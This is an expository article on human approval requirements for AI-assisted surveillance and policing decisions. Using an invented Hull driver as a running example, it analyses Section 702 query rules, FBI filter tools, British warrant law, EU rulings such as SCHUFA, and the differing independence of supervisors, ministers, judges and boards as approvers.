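# Human Approval Requirements for AI-Assisted Decisions in Intelligence and Policing

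## What an approval requirement is and where AI enters the decision

An approval requirement is a rule that forbids officials to take or continue an action until a specified human has agreed. A detective who wants to listen to a suspect's phone calls, for example, usually needs a judge's order first. In the United Kingdom, a police force that wants to keep an undercover officer in place beyond twelve months needs the agreement of a judicial commissioner, one of a group of senior judges who oversee covert powers. The approver is the person or body whose agreement the law requires. The trigger is the legal definition of the act that needs agreement, such as "interception" or "query". These rules are much older than artificial intelligence, but they matter to it because intelligence agencies and police now use automated systems to search records, rank people and write up the results. The approval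 may be the only point in that work where the law requires a human decision about a particular person.

Approval requirements for surveillance took their modern shape between 1968 and 1978. The US Congress passed Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, which governs wiretaps, in 1968, a few months after the Supreme Court ruled in *Katz v. United States* that the Constitution protects telephone conversations. Under Title III, investigators must get a senior prosecutor's authorisation and then a judge's order, and must explain why ordinary methods have failed or probably would. The act did not cover wiretaps that presidents ordered for national security. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency had for years spied on civil rights leaders, anti-war protesters and other Americans. Congress responded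 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a special court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the country. The same year, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Klass v. Germany* that secret surveillance interferes with the right to private life and needs adequate guarantees against abuse. The court considered control by a judge desirable in principle but accepted Germany's use of a parliamentary board and an independent commission.

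### From a flag to a warrant

The path from raw information to an act against a person has seven stages: data, automated flag, analyst's assessment, application file, approval, action and later review. In an invented example, Peter Marsh is a delivery driver in Hull, and the National Crime Agency, which pursues organised crime in Britain, is investigating a smuggling ring.

The agency holds the call records of four suspects and a log of number plates from roads near the port. It needed approval to get the call records, because staff at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the British body that authorises and inspects covert powers, decide on police requests for communications data. This data shows who called whom, when and from where, but not the content. The approval concerned the four suspects, but Marsh is also in the data because he rang one of them twice. AI may already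 be in use at this stage to search the records and to translate or transcribe whatever came with them.

A model then scores every number in the records by how closely its calls and journeys resemble those of known couriers, and Marsh comes ninth out of 2,300. His place on the list is an automated flag, an output that singles out a person, record or place for attention. Nobody, quite possibly, needed permission to produce it. New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security explained in a review of the country's two agencies (Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*) that a warrant authorises the intrusion, not the use of AI as such. An agency there needs no one's permission to use AI in an activity that is already lawful.

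An analyst now opens Marsh's entry. She may read a language model's summary of his contacts, his movements and an old police caution before deciding whether he is worth pursuing. The decision is formally hers, but how much of the judgement is hers depends on how she treats the score. In 2017 the police in Durham, in northern England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and left the decision on custody or rehabilitation to officers. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Union's data protection supervisor, reports that officers frequently followed the tool in practice. It treats the case as an instance of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

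If the analyst wants to go on, someone has to write the application file that makes the case to the approver. A language model can draft this file, and may also have drafted the documents it relies on. American police already use products that turn body-camera audio into a draft report, in which the officer fills in some blanks before submitting it. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that such reports are often the only official record of an incident, and that judges rely on them for many decisions, including findings of probable cause and pretrial detention. A machine's wording can therefore reach the approver as a human witness's account. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* similarly warns of warrant paperwork that presents a face recognition lead as if a person had made a confident match. The National Center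 for State Courts (NCSC) now offers American state judges guidance in *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*.

The next step is approval. A minister decides whether to issue an interception warrant, and under the British "double lock" the warrant takes effect only when a judicial commissioner has also approved the decision. People have begun to use AI at this stage too. Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes a tool that summarises cases for investigators and supervisors, sold by Mark43, a software company with more than 300 public safety agencies as customers. In late 2024, IPCO started looking at AI tools for its own work. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) commits to keeping a human in the loop and not handing IPCO's decisions to the tools.

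With the warrant in force, the agency listens to Marsh's calls. Software can transcribe, translate and rank them. Detectives in the United States are trying out Longeye, which analyses documents, audio and video that police have obtained by warrant (The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*). The calls are also new data, so if Marsh talks to his sister every evening, she may be flagged next. The process would then start again with her, and no approver would have read anything about her.

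Later review happens afterwards, such as when an inspector pulls the file, a defence lawyer challenges the evidence or a tribunal hears a complaint. By then AI may also have helped decide which recordings the agency kept, shared or deleted. IPCO's list of the AI uses it plans to examine covers most of these uses. It includes tools that support applications, help carry out authorised activity, analyse the data obtained, or manage its retention, sharing and deletion. The flag is harder to place, because a score built from public posts or bought data seems to fall within that list only if somebody later uses it to support an application.

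### How much of this already happens

Police use of AI is fairly easy to document because companies advertise the products, but intelligence agencies' use is harder to document. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had produced its first intelligence report without human involvement and would have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years (Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026)). The agency had tested 300 AI projects in a year, and the planned assistants will draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends, while humans continue to make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency, said in August 2026 that his agency had relied on forms of AI for many years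 and would always need a human to "double-, triple-check" that its use of them complied with the law (ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*).

These are officials describing their own agencies, and their assurances about humans are promises rather than findings. Outsiders have little evidence to check them against. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by a London campaign group, concludes that agencies appear to use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, but the group had to infer much of this from leaks, procurement notices and speeches. Horsley's review deserves the most weight because he examined the systems from inside, with access to classified material. He found that New Zealand's agencies use AI to triage large or unstructured data for human analysts, and that neither agency lets AI make decisions or relies on its outputs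 to make them. That is reassuring about two small and cautious agencies. But this triage happens before the application file, at stages where a system can determine whom the humans look at without making a decision in the legal sense.

### Runaway use

Much of the current interest in approval requirements comes from worry about runaway use, meaning AI use against people that grows in volume, scope or error faster than anyone has decided it should, or that leaders expand without restraint. Runaway use takes four forms, which call for different remedies.

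One is a total number of applications that nobody decided on. IPCO (2025) says its main interest in AI is how the technology may increase the number of people authorities can investigate, and whether it changes the intrusion on their privacy. IPCO authorised over 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, and applications for communications data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and the end of 2024. IPCO does not attribute that rise to AI. But the total is the sum of the individual requests that investigators make and have approved, so AI would put upward pressure on it if it made flags and applications quicker to produce.

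Another is a single error repeated across many people. The clearest example comes from outside policing. The EDPS recounts that in 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, with poorer students affected most. Not every lowered grade was wrong, but the formula was applied to everyone on the same day, so its errors reached far more students than the one class a teacher might misjudge. If the model that ranked Marsh gives too much weight to night driving, its rankings will also be wrong for every baker and nurse in the records who drives to work at night.

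Agencies can also start using a system for new purposes. Police forces commonly justify number-plate camera networks as a way to find stolen cars and wanted vehicles. A Texas sheriff's office used one such network, run by the company Flock, to search more than 80,000 cameras across the United States for a woman who had self-administered an abortion, and then used an AI tool to help write its report on the incident (404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*).

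The last form is deliberate mass use ordered by leaders. Privacy International cites the "Catch and Revoke" programme of early 2025, in which the US government reportedly used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. AI lets leaders act at this scale without having to find and persuade the staff they would once have needed.

An approval requirement is most likely to work against volume, provided that it takes the form of case approval, in which an approver makes one decision about one action against one person or a small named group. Each action then takes some of an approver's time, and a faster model does not give approvers more of it. The requirement can also work against drift if the application must state a purpose and the approver may refuse the application, but it does nothing where a search needs no approval. Repeated error is harder to catch. An approver who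 sees only Marsh's file cannot notice that the same mistake appears in two hundred others, and separate approvers may each pass a few of those files in good faith.

In 1978 Congress was mainly concerned with deliberate mass use, and how much of that an approval requirement can stop depends on whom the approver answers to. An official whom the leader can dismiss will stop very little, but an independent judge who must find grounds for suspecting each named person can stop a good deal, until the leader persuades the legislature to change what triggers the requirement or to accept system approval. Under system approval, someone approves a tool, dataset or procedure once, and individual uses then need a lighter approval or none.

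### A check before the act and an account after it

An approval requirement has someone other than the machine, and preferably other than the investigator, review the case while the action can still be refused. It also supports answerability, a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, because the file names an approver who can be questioned afterward.

An approval rule can provide a check on AI output but fail to secure accountability, as American police reports show. Officers who use Axon's report-writing tool, Draft One, must sign an acknowledgment that AI generated the draft and then sign off on the final version. This is a weak check, but it gives the officer a chance to read and correct each report before it is submitted. However, the acknowledgment need not appear in the published report, and some officers have pasted AI drafts into official reports without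 disclosing it. Police officials in Lafayette, Indiana, admitted that they had "no way to search for these on our end" (Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*). A court can still call the officer who signed. But if one report turns out to contain an invented detail, nobody can find the others that the software drafted, or ask whether the officer saw what a disputed sentence describes or merely left the software's wording in place. Utah and, since October 2025, California require police to give notice that they used AI (AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*). This partly restores accountability but does not make officers read the drafts more carefully.

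### Approval, monitoring and review on complaint

Politicians and companies often promise "human oversight" or a "human in the loop" without saying what happens if the human does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by that question. It defines a person as in the loop if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution, and as on the loop if the process produces its decision by default and the person is able to prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. On an older, widely used scale of automation, the two are neighbouring levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those two levels,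 and for surveillance this seems right. If the responsible official is ill or has four hundred cases waiting, the tap on Marsh's phone begins under a switch but not under a gate.

Everything called an approval requirement here is a gate. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", but they insist that a person who clicks "approve" without judging anything is not overseeing the system. They think well-prepared monitoring can protect people better than a perfunctory gate. That may hold where someone can catch errors in time to correct them, but it is less persuasive for covert intrusion, where the harm is done once the agency has heard the call. Much monitoring of surveillance is also periodic, like the 393 inspections that IPCO carried out in 2024, and periodic monitoring in this taxonomy corrects later decisions, not the current one. Monitoring can also mean setting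 limits before a system runs and revising them later. This is close to the system approval in Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which a court approves yearly procedures rather than individual targets.

Which label applies also depends on the process. The judicial commissioner is a gate for the interception of Marsh's calls, but she is neither a gate nor a switch for the model that ranked him ninth, and she may not know the model exists.

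In review on complaint, a court or tribunal examines an act after the person affected has objected to it. This falls outside the taxonomy, which covers only systems in operation. The person must first know or suspect that something happened, and secrecy hinders even those who do suspect. In November 2023 a Mr Horsfall asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner whether anyone had reported errors over disclosures to Merseyside Police in connection with calls between him and his lawyers. The commissioner would neither confirm nor deny it. Horsfall sought judicial review, and the court refused him permission twice in the autumn of 2024 because he had not shown that the answer was irrational or unlawful. If the recordings prove dull and the agency drops Marsh, he will not get even as far as Horsfall did. The European court reasoned in *Klass* that people who cannot know of the surveillance cannot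 seek a remedy themselves, so the procedures have to protect them. For someone in Marsh's position, that protection comes mainly from the approval and from whichever files an inspector happens to check.

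## What triggers the requirement, and what automated processing escapes it

An approval requirement applies only to the acts specified in its trigger. If a statute requires approval to "intercept" a call, officials may not need approval to sort, compare or summarise the calls they already hold. When legislators wrote these definitions, they mostly pictured a person typing a name, opening a message or signing a decision. Software can reach the same result through a different act, and whether that act needs approval can depend on two or three words of the definition.

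### Section 702 and the "query"

The best-documented example is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad whom the intelligence agencies have targeted. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures each year but does not approve individual targets. When a target writes to an American, the agencies also collect the American's messages, which they call incidental collection. No judge considers whether the government should have these messages.

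Americans' protection comes mainly at the next step, when someone searches the stored data. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, sets out the definition of a query, on which this protection depends. An analyst makes a query when she uses one or more search terms to retrieve "unminimized" Section 702 data, whether the content of messages or details such as who sent them. Data is unminimized, or raw, if the agency has not yet removed or masked irrelevant details about Americans. Before running a query, an analyst must have a foreign-intelligence purpose and a recorded factual justification, and must choose terms that are not too broad.

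The FBI has stricter rules for "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and some American companies and associations. Congress wrote most of these rules into law in April 2024. An agent who wants to search for a US person's name or email address must label the term as a US-person term, write down the specific facts that justify the search and get an FBI attorney's approval. Auditors in the FBI and the Justice Department then check every labeled search.

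All of this depends on the label being right. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, describes an FBI employee who labelled a US-person search as a foreign one to see the results without writing a justification. Employees also mislabel searches by mistake. In a quarterly report of December 2024, the government counted 2,275 US-person queries by the FBI and 56 queries that someone had wrongly recorded as not involving a US person. These numbers are fairly small, and a mislabelled search leaves a record that an auditor can find, but a search that the system does not treat as a search may leave no record.

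### How the filter tools avoided approval

Suppose an FBI agent is investigating a broker in Dubai who buys machine parts for a foreign weapons programme. The broker is a lawful target, so the agent may search for his email address without an attorney's approval. The results include his messages with 140 people, among them Dana Reyes, who owns a machine shop in Ohio. To search for Reyes's address, however, the agent needs a written justification and an attorney's approval.

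The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (18 March 2025) describes another way to reach a person's communications, through an FBI system with an "advanced filter function" that let users pick a case file or a targeted account from a menu. The system then listed the "participants" who had been in contact with that target, sometimes with the number of times each appeared. Selecting a participant brought up that person's communications. In the invented case, the agent could read Reyes's messages after a few clicks, without typing anything about her.

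The Justice Department's National Security Division, which oversees the FBI's use of the act, found that each selection ran a new query of the raw data, with the participant's account as the search term. If the tool had only sorted the messages, there would be a reasonable argument that this was not a new search. The agent had lawful access to the broker's messages, and the FBI's own auditors recognise a category of "post-query actions", which the inspector general's review defines as sorting, certain filtering, and searching within results. But even sorting would have affected which messages were read. Nobody reads thousands of messages in full, so choosing Reyes from a list may decide whether anyone reads hers at all.

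The government took about seven months to shut down the tool after learning of it. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, reports that Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024. The court ordered further reporting in September. The division gave the court its conclusion on 7 February 2025, and by 10 March the FBI had switched the tool off. The division could not say how many of the earlier searches had broken the rules, because it had no access to the historical data.

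This also undermines the government's figures. The 2025 opinion approved the programme for another year and noted that the FBI's record seemed to be improving. In reviews of 17 field divisions, only 171 of 19,364 audited queries (0.9%) failed the querying standard. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, has since told Congress that over 99% of the bureau's queries are compliant (Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). But an audit can only cover searches that the system logged as queries. The Brennan Center argues that the number of US-person searches in 2024 is unknown and probably unknowable, which seems right given what the division told the court. The sharp fall in searches that the government reports for that year is therefore based on an incomplete count.

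The court was also troubled by standing alerts in an FBI system, which attached markings to items containing raw Section 702 data and may have involved queries that no one had asked for. Deletion software could then treat a marked item as human-reviewed and keep it longer than the rules allowed. The FBI turned off the last of these alerts in October 2024 but cannot tell which markings came from software and which from people. The court thought the harm was probably slight.

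The court was less satisfied with a National Security Agency (NSA) system that lets analysts search Section 702 data using identifiers the agency already tracks under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on foreign intelligence. The analysts did not have to confirm that each search met the querying standard. Everyone agreed that these searches were queries, but the reason for each one came from a list the agency had compiled under a different authority. The government said that suspending the automated capability would significantly damage the agency's work, and later declared the searches compliant. The court found that the government's explanation did not fully support that conclusion and demanded more information.

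### The 2026 ruling and the lapse of the law

A year later, the court objected to filters again. Its ruling of 17 March 2026 is still classified, so the public account rests on anonymous sources and government talking points. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the court renewed the programme for a year but criticised filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. It cites a New York Times report that the agencies must re-engineer the tools. The judge reportedly reasoned that narrowing the results to one American's communications effectively turns a search about a foreigner into a US-person query. The government used milder language in its talking points, saying that the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies" and that it had until 16 April to appeal or correct them.

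Accounts differ on how a filter came into use after the FBI had switched one off. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian news report that draws on WIRED, says the FBI restored the old tool after changes that the Justice Department approved. The Brennan Center describes a second, similar tool, which the department also seems to have approved. In both accounts, the lawyers who had classed the first filter as a query accepted a later one that the judge did not. If the reporting is accurate, the court now looks at whose messages the analyst ends up with and gives less weight to what she typed. That would be a significant change for AI tools as well as drop-down menus.

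Nobody outside government can check this, because the government has not published the ruling. Federal law gave it until 13 September to release the opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions. In July, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators that he expected to meet the deadline. On 26 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to demand publication and the names of the officials responsible for the delay, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed, but no outcome is known, and the order was still unpublished as of 4 December. In April, Wyden asked the Senate how it could renew the law while an appeal was pending and nobody knew what reforms were needed (Congressional Record (2026)). He has also warned of a separate secret interpretation of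 Section 702, which Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) distinguishes from the ruling on filters. Reading the statute may therefore not be enough to know what triggers a requirement in practice.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection has continued because a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The March order runs until 17 March 2027. If Congress does nothing before then, the government will generally need a court order for each target whose communications it wants to collect in this way, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would replace system approval with case approval. The court probably could not handle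 anything like 350,000 applications, so the agencies would have to drop most targets or find another authority. Two Republican committee chairmen have already asked the administration to draft an executive order for this purpose, if necessary.

Renewal is still undecided in early December 2026. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office, while Wyden and his allies want a warrant requirement first (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters hoped to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, but *So much to do, so little time* (Jewish Insider, 2026) reports that some lawmakers now fear the bill could fail for the first time in decades. President Trump has said he will support renewal only if it comes with his elections bill. The reach of a warrant requirement for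 queries would depend on how a query is defined. If the government can still treat selecting Reyes from a menu as mere filtering, the agent will not need a warrant for it either.

### Whether a machine that reads makes a query

A filter needs a person to click on a name, but newer tools go through the data before anyone has asked a question. In 2023 the NSA changed its procedures so that a "query" no longer includes "processing", which covers any step that makes raw data intelligible and any machine-initiated step that identifies, labels, curates or organises it. But a step is not processing if it presents information for a human to inspect, or if it uses the information for investigation, analysis or prevention without a human inspecting it.

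The statute contains no exemption for processing, but the court accepted the change. According to the *Texas Law Review* note, the court treated retrieval as the core of any query and reasoned that privacy concerns arise only when someone learns or uses an American's information. It applied the same reasoning to an NSA system that automatically extracts smaller datasets from a larger pool. In 2024 it approved a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tool that mines Section 702 data as it arrives but returns nothing until an analyst submits a query and opts in to the tool.

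The details are classified, so the note infers that these tools resemble a search engine built on a large language model. Such an engine converts each document and the analyst's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A keyword search for "centrifuge" misses an email about "the spinning equipment", but this kind of search may find it. To build the index of these numbers, the model has to process every message, including those of Americans whom nobody suspects.

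The note proposes human observability as the test of whether such a step needs legal scrutiny. Under this test, an automated system can sort or analyse information without scrutiny until an action makes private information observable outside the system. That action can be fully automated. The court gave the example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement. People can observe the listing, so it counts even if no official ever read the underlying messages.

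Suppose a model reads everything in the database overnight and displays one line in the morning, "Dana Reyes, Ohio, probable supplier". Under the note's test, the reading needs no additional scrutiny, but the displayed line does because it reveals something about Reyes to a person. The line also falls outside the NSA's exemption for processing, so it would count as a query and would have needed a factual justification beforehand. Nobody could have written that justification, because nobody knew of Reyes. The note concludes that current AI systems cannot run queries on their own, because they would have to give reasons before seeing the protected data. The test therefore rules out unprompted reports like this one.

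It works less well if the agent asks a question. She might enter "Who could be supplying the broker?" and justify this with facts about the broker. She has made a query, and perhaps a proper one. But the FBI's requirement for an attorney's approval applies to US-person search *terms*, and her question contains none, because Reyes's name appears only in the answer. Human observability shows that something reviewable has happened to Reyes, but it does not replace the missing approval.

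Labels cause a similar problem. If the model tags Reyes as a probable supplier and the tag stays in the index, no one has observed anything. Months later a human agent runs a lawful search on the broker, and the tag moves Reyes's messages to the top of the results. The agent can explain the search, but no one had to give reasons for the earlier judgement about Reyes.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center makes this point in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The existing restrictions are based on the assumption that someone must enter an identifier to reach a particular American, and that the system records each term. A language model matches on meaning, so if asked who is organising a protest, it could name a person whose messages never contain the word "protest". It could also write and refine its own search terms. Patel sees the same problem with masking,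 which replaces an American's name in intelligence reports with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must make a formal request, which the agency logs, but a model that has processed enough reports may identify USP1 without a request.

Patel describes what the technology allows, but she has no documented case of an agency using it this way. Any analysis the court has made of AI in the programme is classified. The note is probably right that the protest question would be a query, but Patel is right that it would still avoid the additional rules for US persons, which matter most to the American whose name appears in the results.

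The March 2026 ruling may offer a remedy. If narrowing the results to one American makes a US-person query, an answer that singles out one American could count as one too. The software would then have to withhold the name until someone approved its release. The FBI has tried a similar control. From 2021 its system let agents run a US-person search but required a written justification before they could open the contents. Reviewers found that some agents had used workarounds to read the contents without writing a justification, and in September 2023 the FBI began requiring it before the search. With an AI tool, agents could not write the justification first, because they would have no name to justify until the model produced it.

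Any such remedy would apply only to Section 702 data. The NSA also collects communications in bulk overseas under Executive Order 12333, without court supervision. Patel points out that the FBI has no specific rules for searching that data for Americans, only a general requirement that the search have a valid purpose. A search for the same email from Reyes could therefore require an attorney's approval, a written justification and an audit, or none of these, depending on where the government collected the email.

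### Rules that apply only when the machine decides

Other rules depend on how much the machine contributed to a decision about someone. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal, though agencies can waive them.

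The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border and immigration enforcement, has rebutted that presumption for several of its tools by arguing that it does not fully rely on their outputs when it decides or acts. One of these tools is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by the defence company Anduril, which picks out objects in camera images of the border and alerts agents if one is probably a person. According to the department's inventory of AI uses, the tower "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect".

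The department's separation of leads from decisions is sensible in principle. Border agents have long responded to ground sensors and telephone tips, and no one would call a sensor alert the basis for an arrest. The agent who responds can see whether a person or an animal is there, and needs her own legal grounds before detaining anyone. If every lead counted as a principal basis for whatever followed, the label would cover almost any software that helps an investigator, and the agency would spend its effort on paperwork for trivial tools.

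Froude (2026) makes this criticism in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the tower's alerts determine where armed officers go, and an encounter with them can seriously affect a migrant even without an arrest. Froude also argues that people cannot review an output as if they had never seen it. By the time a human looks, the system has already filtered the information. She raises the same objection to ELITE, an app that immigration agents use to map potential deportation targets in an area.

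Froude's argument about influence goes rather far, since almost any information influences the person who reads it. A simpler objection is that the department has answered a different question from the one in the memorandum. An output can be "a principal basis" for a decision without being the only basis, so showing that the department does not *fully* rely on a tool is not enough to take it out of the category.

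It would also help to ask whether the reviewer can check the output. An agent can confirm at a glance that a tower has detected a person. An analyst cannot confirm the position of Peter Marsh, the Hull driver who came ninth out of 2,300 in a ranking of possible couriers, by looking at him. She can only look for other evidence, and she is doing so because of the ranking. Human review is therefore a much weaker reason for applying lighter requirements to the ranking than to the tower.

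European law appears to use a much narrower trigger. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the parallel law for police and prosecutors, prohibits such decisions where the effect is adverse or significant, unless legislation authorises them with safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. If "solely" is read literally, an agency could escape both rules by having an official click a button after the machine has finished.

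The EU's Court of Justice partly closed that route in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

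The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, argued that it had decided nothing. Police work can be split in the same way, with a unit or contractor running a model and officers acting on its results.

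It is uncertain how far the judgment applies to policing, because it interprets the general regulation and concerned a private lender, although the police directive uses nearly the same words. A claimant would also have to prove that officers relied heavily on the score. Such reliance is feasible to prove against a bank with thousands of recorded loan decisions, but much harder to prove against a police unit that keeps its list secret. A claimant would need evidence like that from Durham, where officers frequently followed their tool's risk categories, and outsiders rarely get it.

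In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case on police use of airline passenger records, the same court went further and required a human to review each automated match individually before the authorities act against the passenger. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria without human intervention. The review requirement is closer to an approval requirement than the rule on "solely" automated decisions is, because it applies to every match regardless of how much the machine contributed.

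As written, the American test is broader, since an output can be a principal basis for a decision that a human makes. But the department's reading excludes tools that strongly shape its officers' actions, while the European court's reading of "solely" covers scores that a human formally reviews. In practice, what each test covers depends on who interprets it, and in the American case that is the agency that wants to use the tool.

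### British law on data already held

Under British surveillance law, using AI does not in itself trigger a requirement for approval. The law regulates how an agency obtains data and, for some large collections, how staff select material from them. Once the National Crime Agency has lawfully obtained the call records of four suspects, it generally needs no fresh authorisation to run a model over them, although data protection law still applies. So Marsh's score needs no approval. Investigators need approval only when they want new data, such as his own call records or the content of his calls.

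The rules are tighter for bulk interception, in which GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, collects large volumes of overseas-related communications. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, staff may select this material for examination only for purposes listed in the warrant, and only when necessary and proportionate. They need a further "targeted examination warrant", under the double lock, to select the *content* of communications using criteria that relate to a person known to be in the British Islands, if they aim to find that person's messages. American reformers want a similar warrant for searches of Section 702 data.

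Its trigger has similar limits. Suppose GCHQ runs a model over its intercepted messages to find people who write like couriers, and the model returns several of Marsh's texts. GCHQ would probably not have needed the examination warrant, because the search criteria described a pattern of behaviour and did not relate to Marsh. It would need one once an analyst who knew that Marsh lives in Hull searched for the rest of his messages by his phone number, but by then she would have read the ones that the model rated most suspicious.

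The model's own reading also probably does not count as examination. The word naturally means examination by a person, and the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which governed bulk interception before the 2016 act, referred to material being "read, looked at or listened to" by people. The requirement covers only content, not data about who contacted whom, when and from where, whether that data comes from bulk interception or from the separate power to acquire communications data in bulk.

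The European Court of Human Rights set a minimum standard in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), which concerned the older act. The court described bulk interception as a process that becomes more intrusive as it moves from collection to the study of a particular person. It required prior internal authorisation for search terms linked to identifiable individuals and found that the British system had lacked it. This safeguard depends on an analyst starting with a person and entering a search term. When a model instead searches everyone's data and singles out a person, there is no such term to authorise, which is the same difficulty Patel identifies in the American rules.

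The uses of AI that Privacy International attributed to intelligence agencies in November 2026 would mostly fall into these gaps. Agencies can map relationships using only data on who contacted whom, and can predict movements from location records. Neither requires an examination warrant. Identifying targets can mean searching for a pattern rather than starting with a named person. Staff would still have to show that their selection was necessary and proportionate, and inspectors can check this afterwards. But Privacy International's evidence is largely indirect, so it is unclear how often British agencies do any of this, or how many people like Marsh they find.

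## Who approves: supervisors, ministers, judges and boards

The National Crime Agency needs approval if it wants to listen to the calls of Peter Marsh, the driver from Hull. How well that approval protects him depends largely on who gives it. The usual approvers are a supervisor inside the agency, a minister, a judge or an independent board. They differ in how free they are to refuse, how well they know the case, whether they can judge the technology behind it and whom they answer to. None of them does well on all four, because the people who know a case best usually want it to succeed, while those with no stake in it have to rely on what others tell them.

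| Approver | Independence | Knowledge of the case | Technical skill | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Low: works for the same agency | High | Varies with the unit | Senior officers |
| Minister | Limited: responsible for the agency's success | Reads a file | Relies on officials | Prime minister and parliament |
| Judge | High | Reads a file | Relies on advisers | Nobody for a single ruling, unless the law allows an appeal |
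| Board with a technical member | High | Reads a file, can ask for a presentation | Has its own expert | Courts, where the law allows an appeal |

### Supervisors inside the agency

British police who want to follow Marsh's van covertly through public streets for a few weeks need written authorisation from a superintendent, who must believe that this "directed surveillance" is necessary and proportionate. No minister or judge sees the request, and IPCO's inspectors can examine the authorisation only afterwards. IPCO counted 5,154 such authorisations by law enforcement agencies in 2024. A superintendent should not normally authorise an operation in which she is directly involved, though the official code accepts that this is sometimes unavoidable.

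A good supervisor knows things an outsider cannot get from a file. She may know that the analyst tends to overstate his case, or that the last dozen drivers the model ranked near the top turned out to be night-shift workers. But she is also responsible for the unit's results, and she may have argued for buying the model. Her superiors are likely to notice a failed investigation sooner than an unnecessary one.

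The FBI has the same difficulty, because the approval its agents need to search Section 702 data for information about an American comes from inside the bureau. In 2024 Congress barred political appointees from that approval process, but the career official who approves a search still works for a director the president chose.

### What the European courts require

The EU's Court of Justice requires someone independent of the investigation to approve police access to phone records. *Prokuratuur* (2021) concerned a person known as H.K., whom an Estonian court had convicted of a series of thefts, partly on the basis of phone records that a prosecutor had allowed the police to obtain. Estonian law required prosecutors to act independently and to look for evidence on both sides. But the prosecutor's office also directed the investigation and could later bring the case to trial. The Court of Justice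 held that the approver must be a third party to the investigation and neutral between the state and the suspect, so the prosecutor did not qualify. In 2022 it reached the same result for a senior Irish police officer, even if a police unit with some autonomy assisted him. In both cases, the approver's job was disqualifying, even without evidence of bias.

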